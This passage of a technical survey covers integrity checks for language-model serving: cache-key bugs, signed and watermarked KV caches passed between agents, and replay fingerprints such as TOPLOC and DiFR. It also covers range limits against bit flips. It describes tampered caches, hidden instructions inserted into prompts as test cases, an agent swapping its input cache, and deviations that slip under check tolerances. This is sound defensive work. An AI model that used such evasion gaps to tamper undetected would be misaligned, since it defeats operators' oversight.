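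To measure the effect, Song and colleagues trained one adapter to label the sentiment of reviews correctly and another to invert the labels. The inverting adapter gave the inverted label for 94 of 100 short reviews when it used its own cache, but for only 64 when it loaded the other adapter's. This is close to a worst case, because the two adapters disagreed on every answer. When the instruction-tuned version of a model loaded the base version's cache, accuracy stayed at 94%.

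The problem can also arise during a routine update, while some machines still run the old weights. In one test, a newly started machine loaded outdated blocks for all 100 requests, and its accuracy was 73% instead of 92%.

The solution is to make the lookup key depend on everything that affects the stored numbers. Song and colleagues added the adapter, the version and precision of the weights, and the number format of the cache to the key. Their SGLang version identifies an adapter by a hash of its contents, because an operator can replace the file without changing its name. Their system also separates requests that the operator doesn't allow to share blocks. With these keys, no request in their tests loaded a block from the wrong configuration. The average time to the first token changed by at most 0.34 milliseconds, less than the normal variation between runs. The store needs more space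 because it can no longer merge blocks that only seem identical. With four configurations, it grew from 214 MB to 856 MB.

### Bugs that mix up blocks

An engine can also give a request the wrong block, or write to a block that belongs to another request. One bug in vLLM let a request write its new keys and values into a shared prefix. Another made the engine treat a block as loaded from CPU memory when it had loaded nothing, so the request read whatever data was already in the block. A hash would detect the first bug when the next request matched the block, but it wouldn't detect the second if the engine hashed the leftover data as though it were new.

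*KVGUARD* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for bugs of this kind. The tool keeps a small record for each block, listing which requests may read or write it and which entries the engine has filled since last assigning the block. KVGuard compares these records with what the engine does when it assigns blocks, when it builds the tables that tell the GPU where each request's data is, and when the GPU reads or writes an entry. It doesn't examine the stored numbers, so it can't detect a flipped bit in them.

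KVGuard detected all 29 known bugs that the researchers collected from the histories of vLLM and SGLang. It also found eight new ones and raised no false alarms. Most of the known bugs caused no visible symptom when the researchers reproduced them.

With a 14-billion-parameter model, the tool increased the time per output token by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. With a one-billion-parameter model, generation took up to 3.7 times as long on ordinary conversations and up to 10.8 times as long on long prompts, because the checks took at least as long as the model itself. Cheong and colleagues therefore recommend the tool for testing new software and for use on a small sample of production machines, not for permanent protection.

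### Signed caches

Some systems send a cache from one machine to another, for example when prefill and decode run on separate GPUs, or when AI agents pass each other their caches instead of writing messages. A plain hash is not enough to protect the cache, because someone who alters it on the way can also replace the hash. The sender needs a keyed hash, such as HMAC-SHA256, which only someone with the secret key can compute. The receiver uses the same key to recompute the hash and check that it matches.

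Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, used this method in a system where several specialist agents each read part of the evidence. Each specialist sends a coordinator a short text message and its full cache, and the caches total about 279 MB per problem. The text can look reasonable even if someone has altered the cache, so each cache comes with a signed manifest that lists the sender, the session, the model, a hash of the text message, the shapes and formats of the arrays, and a hash of the data. Because the manifest includes the session, an attacker can't reuse a valid cache from one problem in another.

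The check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem because the earlier runs had saved only descriptions of the caches, so the test showed only that the manifest can distinguish between recorded honest and altered versions. In separate tests on actual arrays, the check rejected a change to a single number, a wrong key and a wrong session, as a keyed hash should by construction.

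When a specialist's cache is rejected, the coordinator can ignore it or use the specialist's text message instead. On 65 problems with evidence split among the agents, ignoring the cache gave 33.8% exactly correct answers, about the same as with no tampering, while using the text gave 18.5%. On 100 problems from another benchmark, using the text did slightly better, at 46% against 45%.

A compromised sender can still produce a harmful cache and sign it with a valid key. Brito and Baquero say that the manifest protects only against changes made after an honest sender hands over the data.

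An attacker could also replace a stored cache with an old version whose signature is still valid. VeilKV, a system described in *When Shuffling Fails* (2026), encrypts stored caches and verifies them before decryption. It chains the blocks by including the previous block's authentication code in each new one. A ledger rejects conflicting versions of a shared prefix, but this works only if the attacker can't replace the ledger with an older copy.

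### A watermark in the numbers

KVMARK puts a secret signal into the keys and values themselves. Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, designed it for agents that pass one growing cache down a line. In each layer, a secret key selects 16 of the 128 numbers in every key and value vector. The key also generates a sign, +1 or −1, for each selected number, with a different pattern for each token and attention head. The sender then adds a small amount $\alpha$ with that sign:

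$$\tilde{v} = v + \alpha\sigma$$

To look for the mark, the verifier multiplies each selected number by its sign. Since $\sigma^2 = 1$, this gives

$$\sigma\tilde{v} = \sigma v + \alpha$$

The signs are random, so the $\sigma v$ terms mostly cancel when the verifier averages many of them, leaving $\alpha$. Suppose the original numbers are 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the signs are +, +, − and −, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The marked numbers are then 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0.4. Multiplying them by the correct signs and averaging gives 0.1, the strength of the mark. With the wrong signs +, −, + and −, the average is zero.

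KVMARK averages over the heads and measures how closely the results match a constant signal. The final score is the mean over all layers, for keys and values together. The cache passes if the score exceeds 0.01.

Beheshti and Xu tested it with four Qwen3-4B agents that solved 500 mathematics problems, which gave 1,500 handoffs. Every score was at least 0.291 with the correct key and at most 0.0070 with wrong keys. The mark had little effect on accuracy, which went from 92.0% to 92.4% on the mathematics problems, from 92.2% to 93.4% on science questions, from 67.2% to 67.7% on programming and from 71.0% to 69.0% on medical questions. All four changes are within sampling error, although 300 medical questions are too few to rule out a real loss of two points.

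The researchers also report 100% detection under attack, meaning that the verifier still found the mark in the altered caches, so those caches pass under KVMARK's own rule. One alteration cut accuracy on the mathematics problems to 1.4% but lowered the score only from 0.307 to 0.302. Storing the cache as 8-bit integers did no harm but lowered the score further, to 0.296. No threshold on this score could reject the harmful change and accept the harmless one, while a signed manifest would have rejected both.

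The scores of individual layers are more sensitive. When the researchers altered the values in 17 of the 36 layers, the average score dropped in exactly those layers. But they compared each cache with its own unaltered version, across 500 samples. An operator who receives a single cache has no such version and would have to rely on typical scores from earlier runs.

KVMARK is better at showing where a cache came from. When the key also depended on the question, only 1 of 500 caches copied from another question passed. KVMARK can also reveal an agent that replaces its input cache with its own. When the second agent did this, the verifier found the first agent's mark in only 3 of 500 caches. Hashes should provide the same evidence, since agents only append to the cache. The operator could keep a hash of the first agent's part and check it again after the last agent finishes.

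The method assumes that the operator's master key stays secret and that all agents use the same architecture. Tokens must also keep their positions, so a system that compresses the cache or drops old entries would cause false alarms. The method does not detect an agent that reads its input, writes harmful content and marks it correctly. For a cache of 14 tokens, marking took 224 milliseconds per handoff and checking took 154. Beheshti and Xu say both times grow in proportion to cache length. At that rate, a 1,400-token cache would take about 22 seconds to mark and 15 to check, though they expect faster GPU code to reduce this substantially.

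A watermark also changes the activations it is meant to protect. KVMARK adds or subtracts 0.3 in the selected keys and between 0.003 and 0.15 in the selected values, depending on the layer. In the first layer, the change to a value is about a tenth of the values' typical spread, far more than bfloat16 rounding. KVMARK is therefore not an integrity wrapper, which by definition leaves the model's activations unchanged. An operator who combines it with other checks has to hash the cache after marking it, and a second run of the model won't match the marked cache unless the verifier adds the same mark.

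## Can a second computation confirm the activations?

A verifier can check a whole model run by repeating it on a trusted machine and comparing the activations. This comparison can reveal errors that checksums and cache hashes miss, such as a wrong result from normalisation or a key that was already wrong when the engine stored it.

With a cryptographic proof of the provider's computation, the verifier would not have to repeat it, but producing a proof takes too long for ordinary service. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs 803 seconds per prompt for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

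### How a replay works

The provider sends fingerprints of its activations along with the answer. The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through its own copy of the model in one prefill pass, which works because a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. It then computes its own fingerprints at the same token positions and measures how far they are from the provider's.

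The verifier needs the model's weights to repeat the computation. A company can check its own service this way, and a customer can check a provider of an open-weight model, but nobody outside the company can check a closed model this way.

Customers have reason to check. Karvonen and colleagues mention a comparison of companies serving the open-weight model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in how they used software tools.

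### Why two honest runs differ

The order of addition depends on the type of GPU, the version of its software libraries and the number of GPUs that share the model, as well as the load on the server. Attention kernels also differ in how they split up the work. In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert may accept only a limited number of tokens at once, so the other requests in a batch can affect which expert processes a token.

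The differences can affect most of the numbers in an activation. In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a Mac with an M4 processor and on an RTX 5090 graphics card. Of the 3,584 numbers they compared, 1,240 matched exactly. When one side ran a quantized version, only 29 matched.

Small activations are the least reliable. Suppose a layer subtracts 4 from a number that one machine has rounded to 4 and another to 4.03125, the next bfloat16 value. The first machine gets 0 and the second gets 0.03125. The inputs differ by less than 1%, but the second machine's result is entirely due to rounding. Large activations are more reliable because they rarely come from such cancellations.

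Differences also build up over a long answer, because each new token uses cached keys and values that already differ slightly. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) measured this growth and found it moderate.

### TOPLOC

TOPLOC compares only the largest activations. Ong and colleagues tested this choice on the small Llama 3.1 model by comparing the last layer's output across two runs, at the 2,048th token of each of 2,000 answers. The exponents matched 99.5% of the time among the 128 largest numbers in each vector, but 91.5% of the time among all 4,096, where about 16,000 exponents were off by 100 or more.

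At every 32nd token, the provider finds the 128 largest numbers in the last layer's output. TOPLOC stores a polynomial that passes through all of them, which avoids storing their positions. Listing the values and positions would take 768 bytes.

With two numbers, the polynomial is a straight line. If the largest activations are 5 at position 3 and 13 at position 7, the line $y = 2x - 1$ passes through both points, and the provider sends only the coefficients 2 and −1. The verifier finds the largest activations in its own run, puts their positions into the formula, and compares the results with its own values. Positions 3 and 7 give 5 and 13. If its second-largest activation is at position 6 instead, the formula gives 11, which the provider never computed and which probably won't match the verifier's value at that position.

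The real version treats each activation's 16 bits as a whole number and uses modular arithmetic, which keeps only remainders after division and so avoids rounding. It also finds a divisor that leaves a different remainder for each of the 128 positions, and uses those remainders in place of the positions. The 128 coefficients and the divisor take 2 bytes each, or 258 bytes per 32 tokens. The full vectors for those tokens would take 262 KB.

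The verifier compares exponents first. It rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 differ. Where the exponents agree, it compares the mantissas and rejects the fingerprint if they differ by more than 10 steps on average or if the median difference is more than 8.

To test how much honest runs differ, Ong and colleagues generated 512 tokens for each of 400 prompts with three models, on A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs. They also tried three attention kernels, in every combination of provider and verifier. For the dishonest runs, they used a different model or put a hidden instruction before the user's prompt.

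| Difference between provider and verifier | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Attention kernel | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid the topics of homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

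With the threshold of 38, TOPLOC classified every run correctly. The researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the errors in these experiments, which normally makes such a result less convincing, but here any threshold between 28 and 66 would have given the same result.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. The margin between 8-bit and bfloat16 arithmetic was narrow in preliminary tests, and Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning and small prompt edits to be hard to detect too. Karvonen and colleagues found that one fixed threshold for all models doesn't detect quantization reliably.

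A single hardware fault would also be hard to detect, because the fingerprints cover only one token in 32. Suppose a fault in the last block makes the provider's model output a wrong word at a token without a fingerprint. The verifier processes that word as part of the text, so its activations for later tokens match the provider's. An error in an earlier block would leave wrong keys and values in the provider's cache, but their effect on the next fingerprint might be smaller than the tolerance. The experiments altered the model, the prompt or the number format for a whole run, so their detection rates don't apply to one-off faults.

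### Activation-DiFR

Activation-DiFR compresses the whole activation instead of selecting its largest numbers. The provider and verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix $P$, which has $k$ rows at right angles to one another. Each multiplies its own activation by this matrix, and the verifier measures the distance between the results:

$$f = Pa, \qquad \hat f = P\hat a, \qquad d = \lVert f - \hat f \rVert_2$$

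Here $a$ is the provider's activation and $\hat a$ is the verifier's. A vector of 4,096 numbers may shrink to 8 or even 2. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection to enough dimensions roughly preserves the relative distances between vectors, so a large change in the activation usually stays large in the fingerprint.

For example, suppose the verifier's activation is (4, 2, −1, 3) and the matrix is

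$$P = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The verifier's fingerprint is (2, −1). The table shows what the verifier would receive from an honest provider using a different GPU and from a provider using coarser weights.

| Provider | Activation | Fingerprint | Distance between activations | Distance between fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with rounding differences | (4.03, 2.02, −1.01, 3) | (2.03, −1) | 0.037 | 0.030 |
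| Coarser weights | (3.6, 2.5, −1.3, 2.8) | (2.3, −1.5) | 0.735 | 0.583 |

Both distances shrink by about a fifth, and the real change remains about 20 times as large as the rounding. A threshold of 0.1 would separate them. But the two-number fingerprint can miss some changes. For example, adding 0.5 to all four activations leaves it the same. Fingerprints with more numbers are less likely to miss a change by accident, but they take up more space.

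Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on two 8-billion-parameter models and on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with about a million output tokens per setup. They averaged the distance over several tokens before deciding. For weights quantized to 4 bits, the AUC over false-alarm rates below 1% exceeded 0.999 with as few as two tokens. The mixture-of-experts model has noisier activations and needed about four tokens.

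Storing the KV cache in 8 bits is a subtler change. The next table shows how much data the provider had to send for it to be detectable with an AUC of at least 0.999 within a 32-token window. The comparison uses calibrated thresholds instead of TOPLOC's fixed ones.

| Model | Provider's GPU | Verifier's GPU | Activation-DiFR, bytes per token | TOPLOC, bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | H200 | H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
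| Qwen3-30B-A3B | H200 | H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | A100 | H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

The averages can be below one byte because only some tokens carry a fingerprint. For Llama, 0.31 bytes per token is 10 bytes in the whole window, or five 16-bit numbers. Using different GPUs raised the requirement about 26-fold for Activation-DiFR and 57-fold for TOPLOC, so matching the verifier's hardware to the provider's reduces the requirement far more than switching fingerprints does.

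Different software can matter as much as different hardware. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with Hugging Face's library instead of vLLM, the choice of tokens shifted about as much as it did with an 8-bit cache. They excluded those runs from their main set of honest runs. Both programs implement the same model, so there is no mathematical basis for deciding whether the exclusion was right. The operator has to decide which differences to accept before calibrating the check.

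### What a match proves

A matching fingerprint shows that the activations are consistent with the specified model and the text, but not that the model generated the text. If a person wrote the answer, a provider could still run the specified model on it and send a fingerprint of the resulting activations. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect when a different model generated the tokens.

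Faults in token selection occur in practice. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. The model's activations could have been correct throughout.

Their second method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice itself. Many serving engines pick a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the largest total. The seed determines the noise, so a verifier with the same seed can add the same noise to its own logits. It then calculates

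$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t} + T g_{t})$$

where $\ell$ is a logit, $g$ is the noise, $T$ is the temperature (the setting for how random the choice should be), $\hat t$ is the verifier's token and $t$ is the provider's. If they chose the same token, $\delta$ is zero. If the verifier's token has a total of 7.20 and the provider's has 7.19, the gap of 0.01 could easily come from rounding. A gap of 2 would be suspicious.

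More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. Token-DiFR checks the answer itself, so it needs no fingerprint, but it needs more text. It took up to 300 tokens to detect 4-bit weights and typically 1,000 to 5,000 to detect an 8-bit cache, because a slightly altered model usually picks the same token as the original, and a matching token is no evidence of the change. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where accuracy matters most.

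The provider must disclose how it generates the noise and let customers set the seed. At a temperature of zero there is no noise, so customers can already run this test on many services, but the result covers only requests made at that setting.

### A learned test without a replay

SVIP replaces the second run with a trained classifier. The provider passes the model's last-layer activations through a small extra network, which compresses them into a vector of about 4 KB, and returns this vector with the answer. The user's software tries to predict a label from the vector. A third party has trained the networks so that the prediction works only if the activations came from the right model. The label also depends on a secret that the user holds, so the provider can't simply calculate it.

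Sun and colleagues trained SVIP for five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters and tested it against six substitutes with at most 7 billion. For each prompt, SVIP wrongly flagged an honest provider 3.0–4.4% of the time and accepted a substitute less than 3% of the time. Checking took less than 0.01 seconds. These error rates are high for a single answer, but if both rates are below 5% and the errors are independent, combining 30 prompts reduces the chance of a wrong verdict on the provider to below 1 in 100,000.

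SVIP tests which model ran, not whether it ran correctly. The substitutes in its experiments were all much smaller models, which should be easier to recognise than a few wrong numbers in the intended model. The platform also has to train new networks for each model, replace a secret after a few hundred prompts and eventually retrain everything. Each retraining takes less than 1.5 hours on one GPU.

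### Committing to the activations before the check

When strangers rent out their machines, the verifier may be dishonest too. Most providers are honest most of the time, so a verifier could save money by approving every run without checking it. VeriLLM prevents this with commitments. A commitment is a short code that prevents the owner of a set of data from changing it later without detection.

VeriLLM builds a Merkle tree by hashing each number, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. To prove a number belongs to the tree, its owner reveals that number and the hashes along its path to the top. For 4,096 numbers, the path has 12 steps.

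VeriLLM splits the model over several groups of machines and records the activations that pass between them. Afterwards, other machines in each group repeat their part of the computation in one prefill pass, starting from the recorded inputs. Each verifier commits to its own result before it sees the provider's. Only then does the system choose random entries, which the verifier has to reveal. If a share $\alpha$ of the entries in a made-up result is wrong, $n$ randomly chosen ones all look right with a probability of at most

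$$(1-\alpha)^n$$

If 10% of entries are wrong, checking 44 randomly sampled entries leaves just under a 1% chance of missing every error. If only one entry in 4,096 is wrong, the same check would miss it almost 99% of the time. The method works because a verifier who skips the work gets most of the numbers wrong, but it would be a poor way to look for one flipped bit.

A mismatch between two machines doesn't show which one is wrong. VeriLLM lets a majority of verifiers decide, and a provider who disputes the verdict can ask for a second, larger group. This assumes that most verifiers in the whole network are honest.

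*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi et al., 2026) avoids the full replay. The provider commits to the activations of every block, using polynomials instead of hashes. The verifier then picks some layers and requests individual entries, along with the inputs that produced them. It can recompute an entry from just those inputs and the relevant weights, so it can work without a GPU.

On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, one inference took 10.2 seconds. The commitment added 99 milliseconds for the provider (0.97% of the inference time), and the check took the verifier 12 milliseconds (0.12%). TensorCommitments detected 96.0% of the alterations in the group's own tests, compared with 82.6% for TOPLOC. For weights quantized to 4 bits, the rates were 90% and 62%. TOPLOC can detect only changes whose effects reach the last layer, whereas TensorCommitments can examine the layer where the change happened.

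The result still depends on which entries the verifier happens to choose. If it selects an altered layer with probability $p_\ell$ and then tests $k$ random entries, of which a share $\rho_\ell$ is wrong by more than the tolerance, the chance of catching that layer is

$$p_\ell\,\bigl[1-(1-\rho_\ell)^k\bigr]$$

If the verifier has a 50% chance of selecting the altered layer, 10% of that layer's entries are wrong and 20 entries are tested, the chance of detecting the tampering is about 44%. Testing more entries could raise this to 50% at most, so the verifier has to cover more layers to do better. Baser and colleagues favour layers whose weights suggest a strong influence on the output, but choose some at random so that a provider can't predict which layers are safe to alter. The scheme needs a trusted party, or several parties together, to generate its public parameters once.

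### Full checks and spot checks

The extra compute needed to replay every answer depends on the balance of prefill and decode. For example, a prompt might have 1,000 tokens and its answer 500, with decode taking four times as much compute per token as prefill. The provider then uses the equivalent of 1,000 prefill tokens on the prompt and 2,000 on the answer. The verifier processes both together as prefill, which takes 1,500, so checking every answer adds 50% to the total compute. With a short prompt and a long answer, the increase approaches 25%.

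Wang and colleagues claim a much lower overhead for VeriLLM, about 1% of inference. But in their timings for a 7-billion-parameter model, checking takes 33 milliseconds and inference takes 1,278, which is an overhead of 2.6%, and recording the results on a blockchain takes another 15 milliseconds. These timings measure elapsed time, which understates the total computation because several machines check different parts of the model simultaneously, and more than one may check the same part.

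Checking a random sample is cheaper in proportion. If the verifier replays each answer with probability $p$, and the provider alters $n$ answers, the chance of replaying at least one altered answer is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Altered answers | 0.1% replayed | 1% replayed | 5% replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

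Quantizing the weights alters every answer, so replaying 1% of answers is very likely to reveal the change within 1,000 answers. In the example above, this adds about 0.5% to the cost. If only one answer is altered, the same check has a 99% chance of missing it, so an operator who needs to rely on a particular answer has to replay that answer.

The formula assumes that a replay always detects an alteration. If replays detect only 90% of alterations, $p$ becomes $0.9p$, and the chance of catching at least one of 100 altered answers at a 1% sampling rate falls from 63.4% to 59.5%. The provider also must not know in advance which answers the verifier will replay. VeriLLM addresses a related problem by making inference and verification requests look the same to the machines.

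Faulty hardware falls between these two extremes. The defective servers that Ma's group studied made errors in bursts. A sample taken between bursts would contain no errors, so spot checks need to continue throughout a machine's working life.

### Generating the first token twice

An operator can also repeat a small part of the computation on the same machine. Huang and colleagues propose generating the first token of the answer twice from the same stored context and comparing the results before continuing. They chose this step because it was especially sensitive to faults in their fault-injection experiments.

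The extra pass processes one token and takes about as much compute as one decode step, so it adds roughly 0.2% to the decode steps for a 500-token answer. If both passes use the same operations in the same order, a working GPU should produce identical bits, so the wrapper can require the final activations to match exactly. That would catch errors too small to change the token. If the two results differ, a third pass can show which one was probably wrong.

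This check is meant to catch momentary processor errors. Both passes read the same weights and the same cached keys and values, so an error in any of these affects both results equally and the check misses it. The check also misses a mistake that the GPU makes every time. It can catch errors later in the answer only if the wrapper repeats those steps too, and repeating every decode step would roughly double the computation needed for decoding.

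### Deviations inside the tolerance

A provider can do damage without exceeding the tolerance. Shi, Huang and colleagues reported in *The Blind Spots of Detection* (November 2026) that deviations as small as ordinary hardware differences can ruin a model's output without the checks identifying the machine responsible.

One response is to set a separate tolerance for each operation. Each limit can then be tighter, because it has to allow only for the rounding in that operation, not for all the rounding in earlier layers. TAO, a 2026 method, sets these limits by combining theoretical error bounds with measured differences. When two parties disagree about a result, it traces the dispute to the operation where they diverge. In the main tests by Shi and colleagues, TAO identified the machine at fault every time for one of three models and never for the other two, so tighter limits help only in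 some cases.

The choice of reference also affects which machine gets blamed. If the verifier computes the whole model from the original prompt, every machine after the altered one will seem to differ from the reference, even though it did its own work correctly. The verifier can avoid this by repeating each machine's work from the inputs it actually received, as VeriLLM already does. Shi and colleagues point out that this requires storing complete activations instead of small fingerprints. The approach also can't identify a machine whose own deviation is within the tolerance.

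Karvonen and colleagues note that deterministic kernels could let the verifier test for exact equality on matched hardware, with no tolerance. The operations must give the same bits in prefill as in decode, or the verifier would have to recompute the answer token by token. ReproFuse standardises the arithmetic, which could extend exact comparison to mixed hardware.

Exact comparison would also simplify the fingerprints. An ordinary 32-byte hash could cover every activation in every layer, and changing even the last bit of any activation would change the hash. With a shared seed, the verifier could also reproduce the choice of tokens exactly. But every provider would have to adopt the same numerical procedure and accept slower inference. Karvonen and colleagues expect real services to keep using different GPUs and software, so their verifiers would have to rely on a tolerance.

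## Do limits on activation values catch corruption?

The simplest activation check compares each value with a lower and an upper limit. To set these limits, the operator usually runs the model on ordinary inputs beforehand and records the smallest and largest value that each layer produces. The Cauchy–Schwarz limit on matrix products, by contrast, depends on the inputs of each multiplication. During deployment, the wrapper either flags any value outside the recorded limits or clips it to the nearest one. The check is good at catching the very large values that a flipped exponent bit can produce, but it misses most other errors.

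### What one flipped bit does to a value

Suppose a layer's values stay between −50 and 50 on ordinary text, and a fault flips one bit of a value of 0.75 stored in bfloat16. Whether a check for values outside that range catches the error depends on which bit flips.

| Flipped bit | New value | Outside the limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.75 | No |
| Highest exponent bit | 2.6 × 10³⁸ | Yes |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁰ | No |
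| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 | No |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.5 | No |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.754 | No |

Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the value by only 0.5%. Flipping any of the ten bits not shown in the table also keeps the value within the limits, so the check catches one flip in sixteen.

The same is true of most activations. In bfloat16, the highest exponent bit is 0 for every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, and changing only the other bits can't raise the number to 2. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a larger number shrinks it to almost zero, which also keeps it within the limits.

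The check is still useful because the flips it catches do the most damage. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the weights and activations of Llama 3.2 1B. Flips in the sign and mantissa had little effect until about one bit in 100,000 was wrong. When the researchers flipped only highest exponent bits, an average of 1.5 flips per run reduced the model to near-random guessing in 10 of 100 runs.

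A wrapper also has to test for NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a number between 1 and 2 produces NaN. Testing whether NaN is greater than 50 returns false, so a simple comparison would let NaN pass.

RangeGuard is a hardware design that can detect some of the bit flips that shrink a number. It sorts values into a few ranges, such as below 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, and 8 or more, and uses the memory's error-correction bits to protect each value's range. If a 10 turns into almost zero, its range no longer matches the protected one. But RangeGuard requires a new memory controller, so a software wrapper can't provide this protection.

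### Ranger

Range limits were first used to protect image models. Zitao Chen, Guanpeng Li and Karthik Pattabiraman developed a well-known version, *Ranger* (2020). Ranger runs 20% of the training data through the model and records the range of outputs from each activation function, the non-linear step that follows many layers. It then adds an operation that clips later outputs to that range.

In fault-injection tests, Ranger reduced the share of faults that corrupted the output from 14.92% to 0.44% in image classifiers and from 23.76% to 2.49% in models that steer cars. It added 0.53% to the computation. Tighter limits reduced the models' accuracy because they also clipped normal values. According to the developers' laboratory at the University of British Columbia, Intel has built the method into OpenVINO, its software for running trained models.

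Limits don't help if the number format already imposes them. An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values, and engineers usually choose the scale so that these values cover a layer's normal range. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, tested Ranger's limits on six 8-bit models, five for images and one for spoken commands. They found that the limits did not reduce the success of deliberate bit flips, because in 91% of the activation layers the limits matched the format's range.

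### OBSan

A compiler can turn a model into a stand-alone program that no longer runs in PyTorch, so a wrapper can't attach PyTorch hooks to it. In *OBSAN*, Chen, Yuan and Wang (2023) had the compiler insert the checks instead. Their tool, OBSan, raises an alert but doesn't change the activations.

OBSan gives each neuron its own range. It first feeds 90% of the training images to a version of the model that records every neuron's smallest and largest output. The remaining 10% can still widen the ranges, and they also determine how many out-of-range neurons are acceptable. Whenever one of these images widens a range, OBSan counts how many neurons were outside their ranges. If $a$ is the smallest count and $b$ the largest, the threshold is

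$$T = (1-\mu)a + \mu b$$

The researchers used $\mu = 0.3$. If the counts ran from 1 to 101, $T$ would be 31, and OBSan would flag any image that pushed more than 31 neurons out of range. A higher $\mu$ means fewer false alarms but more missed images.

Chen, Yuan and Wang tested OBSan on three image classifiers with 7,162 to 26,570 neurons. They used 10,000 normal images, 10,000 crafted to mislead the model, and 10,000 with some regions replaced by random noise. They then reduced the overhead by converting the whole model to 8-bit arithmetic and removing the checks from the layers with the smallest weights. The table gives averages over the three models.

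| | Full checks | With both optimisations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images flagged | 1.63% | 1.67% |
| Crafted images missed | 0.79% | 1.77% |
| Noisy images missed | 3.65% | 32.41% |
| Added time, compared with the original model | 121% | 48% |
| Added time, compared with the same model without checks | 121% | 132% |

The drop from 121% to 48% makes the checks look much faster than they are, because most of the saving comes from running a faster model. The optimised checks more than double the running time of an 8-bit model without checks. The time the checks add fell by about 30%, from 2.6 to 1.8 milliseconds per image. An integrity wrapper couldn't use the 8-bit conversion, because the conversion changes the model's weights.

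OBSan detects crafted images at a high rate because it counts small violations across thousands of neurons, which makes it similar to a statistical profile of several features. A single limit per layer would rarely detect such images. The same counting rule makes OBSan less suitable for hardware faults, which the researchers didn't test, because one corrupted neuron would not trigger an alert unless the error spread to many others.

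The ranges may also be harder to learn for a language model, because a chatbot receives text in many languages and on almost any subject. These classifiers sorted small pictures into ten categories, so the training images probably covered most of their normal inputs.

### Naturally huge activations

In language models, a few normal activations are enormous. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found some up to 100,000 times larger than others. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, these appear at only two fixed positions in the vector, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their size hardly depends on the input, and they draw attention towards the tokens where they occur.

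A range check therefore can't treat every huge value as a fault. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that setting these activations to zero wrecked some models but did much less harm to others.

A single limit for a whole layer must be high enough to allow the layer's largest natural value. Suppose that value is 4,000, while everything else in the layer stays below 50. Flipping the fifth-highest exponent bit of 3 in bfloat16 gives 768, which is far above the usual range but below a limit of 4,000. The problem is worse in float16, where flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies a small number by only 65,536. A value of 0.01 becomes about 655, so the same limit would miss even this flip.

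Since massive activations stay at fixed positions, a wrapper could give each position its own limits. Only the few positions where massive activations occur would then need loose limits. Storing a lower and an upper limit for every position in the small Llama 3's residual stream after every block would take 512 KiB.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to a single number in the input of one feed-forward step, at a position fixed for each model. The step produces massive activations when this number is large enough or, in some models, small enough. A fault in this number could therefore create or remove a massive activation without producing any value outside the limits.

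### Setting limits from the first token

*FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a method for language models, sets new limits for every request. It records the smallest and largest values in each protected layer while the model produces the first token. It then doubles these values and uses them as limits to clip activations for the rest of the answer. This first pass processes the start of the prompt, where massive activations usually occur, so the limits can allow for them.

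This avoids both a long calibration and limits taken from the wrong kind of text. Running 20% of a task's training data through one of the study's models took up to 217.5 hours on an A100. With limits taken from other datasets, such as tweets or translations, OPT-6.7B lost 1.09–1.81% of its correct answers on a question-answering task even without faults. A single random bit flip corrupted 0.92–3.03% of answers across the unprotected models, so badly chosen limits could do about as much harm as the faults.

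Doubling the limits matters because one pass doesn't show the full range of normal values. Without the doubling, the protected Qwen2-7B model gave more wrong answers than the unprotected one. Widening the limits by only 25% removed most of these extra errors.

FT2 protects a layer if its output reaches the next matrix multiplication without passing through an activation function or a scaling step, either of which can shrink an error. In Llama-style models, it protects the value and output projections in attention and the up- and down-projections in the feed-forward block. Huang and colleagues found the expanding feed-forward layer the most resilient in their LLMFI tests, so the two studies partly disagree about where protection matters.

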